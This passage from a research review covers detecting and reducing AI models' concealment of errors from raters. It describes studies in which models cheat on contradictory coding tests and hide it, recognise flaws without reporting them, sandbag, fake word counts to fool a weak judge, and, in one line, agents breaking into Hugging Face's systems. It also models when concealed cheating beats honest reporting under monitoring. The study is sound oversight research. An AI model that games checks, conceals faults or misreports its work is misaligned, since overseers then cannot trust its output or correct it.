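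The county also needs summaries of the intact reports, to check that neither version marks every rating as missing. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses clean copies in this way. It makes three more copies of each paper and plants about four errors in each, from subtle to blatant, so that no copy has an unrealistic number of errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a tool that flagged nearly everything could have scored well.

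Planted defects are often invalid. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its planted errors and judged 33 valid, 2 not to be errors and 5 ambiguous. *FLAWS* (2025) used models to insert errors into computer-science papers outside machine learning, and filtering kept only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Using a model to search for planted defects is also risky. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of them when it read one document at a time and 2.8% in large batches, where it also reported absurd insertions that no document contained.

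Impossible coding tasks are a cheaper test. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the specification. Running five models through 600 attempts cost $14.23. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, usually without clearly explaining the conflict.

But the instructions were ambiguous, because they told the agent to follow the specification and also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence that gave the specification priority and allowed the agent to report a conflict, and none of the models cheated in 280 further attempts. Researchers should therefore state in a planted request which instruction takes priority, or run it with and without that statement.

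Results also depend on the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts here, but in Ghosh's run of ImpossibleBench it fitted its code to the false test in 43% of the one-off tasks.

### Step 6: Ask for specifics

Under the engineers' answer key, "the beam is corroded" has so far counted as correct even when the inspection report gives a loss of 12 millimetres. Such vague findings make up 40 of the old version's 700 correct findings and 140 of the new version's 690. The county asks both versions for the missing figures and allows "I don't know" as an answer.

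| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right findings that were already specific | 660 | 550 |
| Vague findings, right figure when asked | 25 | 70 |
| Vague findings, wrong figure when asked | 10 | 50 |
| Vague findings, "I don't know" when asked | 5 | 20 |

With the follow-up question, the old version gives 685 specific, correct findings and the new version gives 620. The new version could have supplied 70 of the missing figures. In another 50 cases, vague wording had kept a wrong figure out of the summary.

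Scoring answers that vary in detail requires a key with several levels of detail. *InFact* (2025) gives the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, where the hospital, Honolulu and the United States are all correct answers. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) reports both accuracy and a utility score. Accuracy counts a correct year as right even when the key has a full date, while the utility score gives less credit for less detail.

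A vague answer is sometimes the best a model can honestly give. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) combines several specific answers from a model into a broader one, which can be right even when all the specific answers are wrong. A model that guesses 1911, 1913 and 1914 may know the decade but not the year. Penalising it for answering "in the 1910s" would encourage it to guess, so a broad answer should earn some credit, and more if the model also says it doesn't know the exact year.

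### Step 7: Train a control on ground truth

Finally, the county trains another copy of the old version on the same reports and for the same number of steps, but rewards it for matching the engineers' lists. This control gets 790 findings right and 100 wrong, leaves out 80 without saying so, and marks 30 as missing or uncertain. Hurried raters accept a third of its errors. So the model could improve, and rewarding it for accuracy did not make its errors much more convincing.

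If the control had also stayed at 700 correct findings, the county could not have blamed the raters for the model's failure to fix its errors. The same was true of Zhou's small models when they had to answer without reasoning. The control's reward must also count omissions as well as precision. Outsiders can rarely run this test.

On these results, the county should keep the old version, or train again with slower rating and a penalty for missing findings.

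### Measures for text, code, images and video

The same procedure works in other media with different measures. The second column of this table lists scores that can improve through concealment alone.

| Medium | Misleading on its own | Check for correctness | Coverage to hold fixed | Planted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Factual precision | Required claims compared with the sources | Required claims and their level of detail | A source with a necessary page removed |
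| Code | Runs without an error message, passes visible tests | Hidden tests, including malformed input | Features, files and rows processed | A missing column, or a test that contradicts the specification |
| Images | Few malformed parts per image | People inspect requested objects at full size | Requested objects, their size and visibility | A prompt that requires both hands to be in view |
| Video | Smoothness, few distorted frames | People count distortions in clips with equal movement | Amount and kind of movement | Frozen, slowed and jittered copies, to test the raters |

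For images, the planted test uses prompts that make the difficult part hard to avoid. If a generator draws fewer malformed hands only because it hides more hands, prompts that require visible hands should reveal that.

### Flaws that a model recognises but does not report

These tests show what happened to an error, but not whether the model could have pointed it out. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models by imitation to summarise one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. Each model learned all the tasks together, so any information about a flaw that it could use in one task should have been available in the others.

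To compare these abilities on one scale, the researchers had a model write two summaries and choose between them:

- **Recognition.** The model kept the summary it considered less likely to be flawed.
- **Criticism.** The model criticised both summaries, a person judged whether each criticism was valid and how severe it was, and the summary with the less severe valid criticism was the one to keep.

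People then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same model. A summary chosen at random wins 50% of the time. A perfectly chosen one wins 75%, because half the time the ordinary summary is already the better one, which counts as a tie. If summaries chosen by recognition win more often than those chosen by criticism, the model has some information about flaws that is missing from its criticisms.

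On summaries, recognition won more often than criticism, and the gap did not shrink in more capable models. Recognition also won more often on a logic puzzle, but with no clear pattern across model sizes. Criticism did better on addition and a reading test, perhaps partly because a program checked each criticism on those tasks, which let the model benefit from lucky guesses.

The gap can reflect more than withheld knowledge. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries are often flawed without detecting the flaw in a particular summary. Their only ground truth for the summaries was the judgment of labellers, who miss flaws. Their models were also not trained with reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show whether training on ratings widens the gap.

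#### Later measurements

Later studies compared the flaws models notice when asked with those they mention unprompted. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected science questions with a fatal flaw, such as a false premise. Four older models, including GPT-4, pointed out the flaw in 10–35% of cases when told only to answer, and in 75–95% when asked whether the question had a problem. The 75–95% figure needs a comparison with sound questions, because all the test questions were flawed and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

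Ahn and colleagues also examined 646 cases in which GPT-4 recognised a flaw in a question only when asked about it. In about a quarter of them, it had answered the part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest. For instance, it explained the role of enthalpy in metalworking without correcting the claim that quenching and tempering are the same process. A claim-by-claim check of the answer would miss this kind of avoidance.

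Models that write out their reasoning allow a more direct comparison. Ozer and Nti had two judges, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read the reasoning and final reports from all 467 attempts in which an agent cheated, including attempts by two models they added later. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the tested models.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Recognised but not disclosed |
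|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Nearly all the agents recognised the conflict, but they differed greatly in whether they reported it. Most of the remaining reports disclosed it only partially, for example by mentioning a "compatibility value" without admitting that it broke the specification. The recognition figure may be too low for GPT-5.6, which provides only a summary of its reasoning.

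The gap also appears outside coding. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on requests for recommendations with faulty premises. In 26.9% of the cases where a model's reasoning identified the fault, its final answer did not mention it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that when models do object, they can obscure the correction by mixing it with agreement, so researchers should count clear and ambiguous admissions separately.

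#### How much unreported knowledge is there?

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's and 28% when the error was its own would have a "blind spot" of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct such errors but did not.

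Those were mostly errors that Tsui had inserted. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the errors they had really made when these were presented as the user's. Many natural errors therefore seem hard for a model to recognise, and rewarding candour alone would not reveal them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) similarly finds that models verify facts better than they produce them only after enough exposure to those facts in training.

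A model that notices an error and doesn't report it isn't always concealing it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that recovered from mistakes planted in their reasoning and gave the right final answer without mentioning the mistakes. Those models repaired the error, and silence about an error is a failure of disclosure only if the error remains in the output.

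### When there is no ground truth

When nobody can yet establish the correct answer to a question, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, count an answer as correct until a critic demonstrates a specific error in it. A person who can't verify a 50-page proof may still be able to check a counterexample to one of its steps. A critic can also win by showing that an answer is too vague or incomplete to check, so being vague is a poor way to avoid criticism.

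In their trial, eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. Other models judged the disputed criticisms, and people with advanced degrees decided the cases where those judges disagreed. This took about 90 hours of human work and $3,300 in model fees. The models' ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on three existing mathematics benchmarks.

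An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Training could also raise a model's survival rate by making its errors harder to find. Researchers comparing a model before and after training should therefore use critics that played no part in the training, and repeat the comparison on the saved answers when stronger critics become available.

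Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use agreement between models in a less direct way, called peer prediction. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely model B's answer is, first without and then with model A's answer to the same question. Model A's score is

$$\log P(B\mid A)-\log P(B)$$

If A's answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. An evasive answer that gives the expert no information leaves the estimate at 20% and scores zero.

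Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on questions with known answers, but didn't use those answers in the scoring. With this method, a tiny expert model could help distinguish honest from deceptive models more than 100 times its size, whereas ordinary judge models did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction took 20–80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10–30 for an ordinary judge.

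But the deceptive models were following instructions to deceive, and the mathematical guarantee covers the case where one model deviates while the others answer honestly. Models trained with the same raters might all learn the same plausible error, and their answers would then predict one another well.

#### When experts disagree

Neither method settles cases where informed people disagree about what counts as an error. Marro and colleagues caution against extending theirs to such areas, which may include ethics and policy. Saunders and colleagues suggest using more knowledgeable people as a stand-in for ground truth and less knowledgeable people as the raters being tested, but they note that every output may be open to criticism when people's preferences differ.

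When experts disagree, evaluators can still test for masking under each expert's standard. Suppose two engineers review 100 recommendations from each of two versions of a model, old and new, on whether to close a bridge. The stricter engineer rejects 60 from each version, and hurried raters accept 18 of the rejected old ones and 33 of the rejected new ones. The more lenient engineer rejects 40 from each, of which the raters accept 10 old and 20 new. The false-positive rate rises from 30% to 55% under the stricter standard and from 25% to 50% under the more lenient one, so there is evidence of masking whichever engineer is right. If the rate rose under only one standard, the conclusion would depend on which engineer was right.

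The engineers can also still check parts of the advice. They can agree on whether a quoted measurement is in the inspection report, and they can plant defects that both consider serious. They can add the main argument for each side to the list of required content. If both arguments appear in 70 of the old recommendations and only 30 of the new ones, the county has evidence of avoidance without having to decide whether the bridge should close.

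## Training methods meant to reward fixing or admitting errors

Some remedies for hidden errors fix a particular rater or reward, for example by having a judge commit to its own answer before grading, making a reward balance precision and coverage, or making it account for lost movement in video. Researchers have also tried three more general approaches: helping raters find more errors, rewarding models for admitting that they can't do a task, and rewarding honest reports separately from task performance.

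### Critics for human reviewers

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code. People inserted bugs into programs and compared several criticisms of each program. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell which criticisms had found it, and the critic learned from their choices through RLHF. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues report in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that such critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

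Reviewers preferred the critic's comments in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs. The comparison was with human criticisms according to the paper's abstract, but with ChatGPT's according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, so it is unclear which the figure refers to. The critic also invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone, while catching about as many real ones.

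A critic that helps raters notice errors lowers the false-positive rate, so a model gains less by hiding errors. But these results concern what reviewers find, and don't show whether a model trained on the reviewers' verdicts writes better code.

OpenAI's later code reviewer can read a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they decided which comments it should make. A comment is worth making if

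$$P(\text{right})\times\text{saving}-\text{cost of checking}-P(\text{wrong})\times\text{cost of a false alarm}$$

is above zero. Suppose a real bug costs 60 minutes if it slips through, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. The deployed reviewer therefore stays silent about some real bugs. For the checks used in training, OpenAI prefers the opposite balance and accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors.

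The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Programmers altered the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. When the team gave the reviewer less computing time, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. That might mean the agent's bugs are harder to see, but the two kinds of code may differ in other ways. Trębacz and colleagues see no sign that oversight has weakened much, though they acknowledge that they have no direct measure. The reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model, and the test with known bugs can't reveal errors that the reviewer and the programmers both missed.

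### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Developers can train a model to write solutions that are easier to review, instead of improving the reviewer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether each is right. The prover has to write convincing solutions, sometimes with the right answer and sometimes with a wrong one. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, using the answer key, and the process repeats. The aim is a verifier that accepts the prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution.

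This made the prover less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to give correct answers solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the "legibility tax."

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the loss by training a solver only to be right, and then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answers. Their models had 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion.

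| Model | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say may explain much of its low score. They also didn't have people check the solutions, so they can't say whether the translations help a human reader.

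The translator keeps the solver's answer, including any errors, and 43% of the answers here were wrong. In the theory behind the method, the translator should make wrong answers as convincing as right ones, and only a good verifier prevents this from becoming masking. In practice, Kim and Lee used the answer key to penalise a translation that made a wrong answer more convincing than average. But a less convincing translation of the same answer lost a fixed 2 points, which was always the larger penalty with their settings. The reward therefore still discouraged translations that let a wrong answer look wrong.

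*DeepSeekMath-V2* rewards repair and disclosure together. The model writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, and a verifier scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. If $s$ is the verifier's score, $s'$ is the score the model gives itself, and $m$ is a rating of how well founded its criticisms are, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,m\,(1-|s'-s|)$$

The model earns 0 for a worthless proof that it calls perfect, 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails, and 1 for a correct proof with an accurate assessment. This scheme always rewards the model for admitting failure, but less than for succeeding.

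The factor $m$ comes from a second verifier, which checks whether the faults a criticism describes are real. DeepSeek introduced it because the first verifier could earn full reward in its own training by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing faults that didn't exist. With the second check, the average quality of the first verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate.

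Human experts graded the best proofs that the resulting model found in an extensive search. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and on problems it had not fully solved, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. Both parts of the reward still depend on the verifier. If the verifier accepts a wrong proof, the model gets the full reward by rating the proof correct too.

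### Rewards for admitting failure

Most tasks don't call for a written self-assessment, and a model may only need to stop or say "I don't know". In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give 1 point for success, $c$ points for such a fallback and 0 for an error, with $c$ between 0 and 1. An attempt with a chance $q$ of success earns $q$ on average, so the model should try when $q>c$ and fall back otherwise.

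In practice, this simple reward often makes a model give up altogether. Suppose $c=0.5$ and a model produces ten answers to a problem, of which one is a success, six are fallbacks and three are errors. The average reward is 0.4, and training reinforces any answer that scores above that.

| Outcome | Number | Simple reward, relative to the average | With the revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | +0.60 | +0.47 |
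| Fallback | 6 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Error | 3 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The simple reward reinforces falling back, which suits the model's present ability, since only one attempt in four succeeds. But the model can't improve if it stops making attempts. Once it nearly always falls back, it produces almost no successes to reinforce, and Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero.

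They showed this with a small network that had to find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square nearby. Every maze had a solution. With $c=0.1$, the network stopped retreating, and with $c=0.2$, it solved some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, it soon always retreated.

#### How the revised method keeps a model trying

The simple reward maximises $p_S+c\,p_F$, where $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success, fallback and error on a given task. The revised method, GracefulRL, maximises

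$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so a rare success gets a large weight. Within a group of answers, the successes split a weight of $1-c$ equally, and the answers that are not errors, including the successes, split a weight of $c$ equally. The single success in the example gets 0.5 plus a seventh of 0.5, or 0.57. Each fallback gets 0.07, which is below the ten-answer average of 0.1, so training now slightly discourages falling back. It would encourage falling back if more than half of the answers were errors.

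If attempts at a problem succeed with a fixed chance $q$ below $c$, the simple reward is highest when the model never tries. The revised formula is highest when the model tries a fraction $(1-c)/(1-q)$ of the time, which is 22% for $c=0.8$ and $q=0.1$. The drawback is that the model keeps making some attempts that will probably fail, but these give it a chance to improve. Some attempts in the sample still have to succeed, because ten fallbacks contain nothing to reinforce.

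#### Results on mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the most cautious instruction reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The cautious model declined to answer at least 73% of the problems, so it eliminated most of its former errors by admitting failure rather than by finding the correct answer.

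The simple reward with $c=0.4$ taught the smaller model to decline every training problem. With the revised method, the model solved 21% and declined 58%. The revised method may be a more robust fix than starting with high rewards and lowering them later, because it requires less tuning.

In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding caution also raised the win rate. A 4-billion-parameter model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17% when rewarded only for winning. With $c=0.5$, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6%. Arora and colleagues suggest that avoiding risky moves kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

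They did not test coding agents or long tasks, and their grader always recognised an error. If a grader accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, an attempt earns $q+(1-q)f$. With $q=0.1$ and $f=0.6$, that is 0.64, so the model no longer gains by choosing a fallback worth 0.5. It could also raise its reward by making its wrong answers more convincing.

#### When admissions compete with concealment

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) analyses this competition in a mathematical model. An agent can work honestly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task is impossible. Suppose solving a task earns 1 point and honest effort takes off 0.1. Concealed cheating takes off only 0.05, but a monitor catches 10% of it and the agent then earns nothing for the task, so cheating earns 0.85 on average. A report also earns 1 point, but the developer checks 20% of reports and gives nothing for those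 found to be false.

The agent's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks the task is to be impossible. Below about 6%, honest work has the highest expected reward, and above 25%, reporting does. Between these values the agent does best by cheating, because a report is too likely to turn out false. Checking only 16% of reports would eliminate this range, so checking more reports can increase concealment. Checking even fewer would lead the agent to report tasks it could probably have solved. The developer can't find the right rate from the monitor's flags, because that rate depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

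The order in which rewards are introduced may matter too. In some of Hochberg's simulations, a single network handled all kinds of task. When the reward for reports was introduced at the same time as the penalty for detected cheating, reports often failed to replace concealed cheating. With Adam, a common training algorithm, this failure occurred in every run. Rewarding reports from the start prevented the failure in nearly all runs. Hochberg chose the payoffs in these simulations, and no one has measured the corresponding values for a language model.

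#### Tests on a frontier model

OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 Thinking for admitting failure on impossible tasks. These included coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle, tasks whose web tools returned errors, and questions about missing images. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card (2025) compares the model's rates of deceptive responses with those of the earlier o3 model.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
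| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |

The tests closely resemble the training tasks, so they show that the model learned to admit these kinds of failure. A monitor that read the models' reasoning in a sample of ordinary conversations flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The lower rate is better evidence of wider improvement, but the models differ in many ways, and OpenAI does not compare GPT-5 Thinking with a version trained without these rewards.

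OpenAI began expanding its graders after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to Hochberg, a model can now also earn reward by pointing out that a task is broken, asking what the user meant, or stopping before it does harm.

### A separate reward for an honest report

In those methods, an admission competes with the answer for reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that competition. The model first answers the user as usual. It then receives a message requesting a "confession", which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward for cheating and can earn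 more by admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

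#### Why honesty could be the easier way to score

In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge accepted more of these false counts, but the model confessed more accurately and eventually admitted nearly all the violations.

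Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the same judge could have opposite effects. Following the instruction is hard, so a false label may be the model's best chance of a high score. Admitting the violation is easy, and the judge can confirm it by checking the sentence the model points to. If the judge accepts a true admission with probability $h$ and a false denial with probability $g$, honesty earns a higher score on average when $h>g$, even if the judge can sometimes be fooled.

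Barak and colleagues also compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it more often said after the training that it had broken an instruction, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. When it had behaved well, the confessions changed little. On a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the confessions appeared to get worse. In most of these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

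There is some evidence that models that learn to admit ordinary mistakes also become more likely to admit more serious ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When questioned, these models were also more likely to reveal hidden objectives they had pursued in sabotage tasks.

#### Can a model game its confession?

The condition $h>g$ can fail when the misconduct is subtle. Suppose a model has tampered with a measurement, and the judge would notice only one time in a thousand. A denial then succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the tampering is so complicated that the judge misunderstands a true explanation one time in twenty, an admission succeeds only 95% of the time, so the model gets more reward by denying it. The model might also list several trivial faults to make the report look thorough. The word-count experiment doesn't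 test this case, because a wrong count is easy to confirm once someone points it out.

Most of the missed confessions that OpenAI examined happened because the model had not realised it had done anything wrong or because the instructions were ambiguous. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the confession form's questions honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

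Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination* (2026) includes an example of a control model that had no implanted misbehaviour but "confessed" to specific, sinister-sounding goals when asked. A detailed confession therefore needs checking against what the model did, just as DeepSeek's second verifier checks criticisms of proofs. Training can also suppress true confessions. *AuditBench* (2026) gave models hidden behaviours such as flattery, then trained them not to admit these behaviours, and they admitted them less often.

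Asking a model general questions about its own conduct works much worse than asking for a confession about a finished answer, which at least gives it something concrete to assess. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted from an abstract description how they would behave in a situation. When asked directly, they made predictions that correlated at only 0.04 with their behaviour and tended to understate harmful conduct.

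A related approach uses lie detectors in training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that this can make models either more honest or better at evading detection, depending on the conditions.

### Which methods reward repair

| Method | Rewards repair | Rewards disclosure | Tests on leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics for reviewers | Yes, if the reviewers' verdicts serve as the training reward | No | OpenAI uses a reviewer in practice but has not reported its effect on training |
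| Solver and translator | Yes, using an answer key | No | Kim and Lee tested a model of 7 billion parameters |
| Proof with self-assessment | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek tested it on a leading open model of 2025 |
| Graceful failure | Yes | Yes | Arora and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters; GPT-5 had a related reward |
| Confessions | No | Yes | OpenAI tested GPT-5 Thinking with a small amount of training |

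Confessions could still lead to repairs if developers use them to find and correct the flawed test or grader that rewarded a shortcut. This would be better than lowering the reward for answers whose faults the model confesses, which would favour answers with unconfessed faults and so undo the separation that makes honesty safe. In Hochberg's model, concealment is never worthwhile once cheating earns no reward, whether or not anyone detects it. But developers can correct only the flaws they find, so the remaining shortcuts will tend to be those that neither the monitors nor the confessions reveal.
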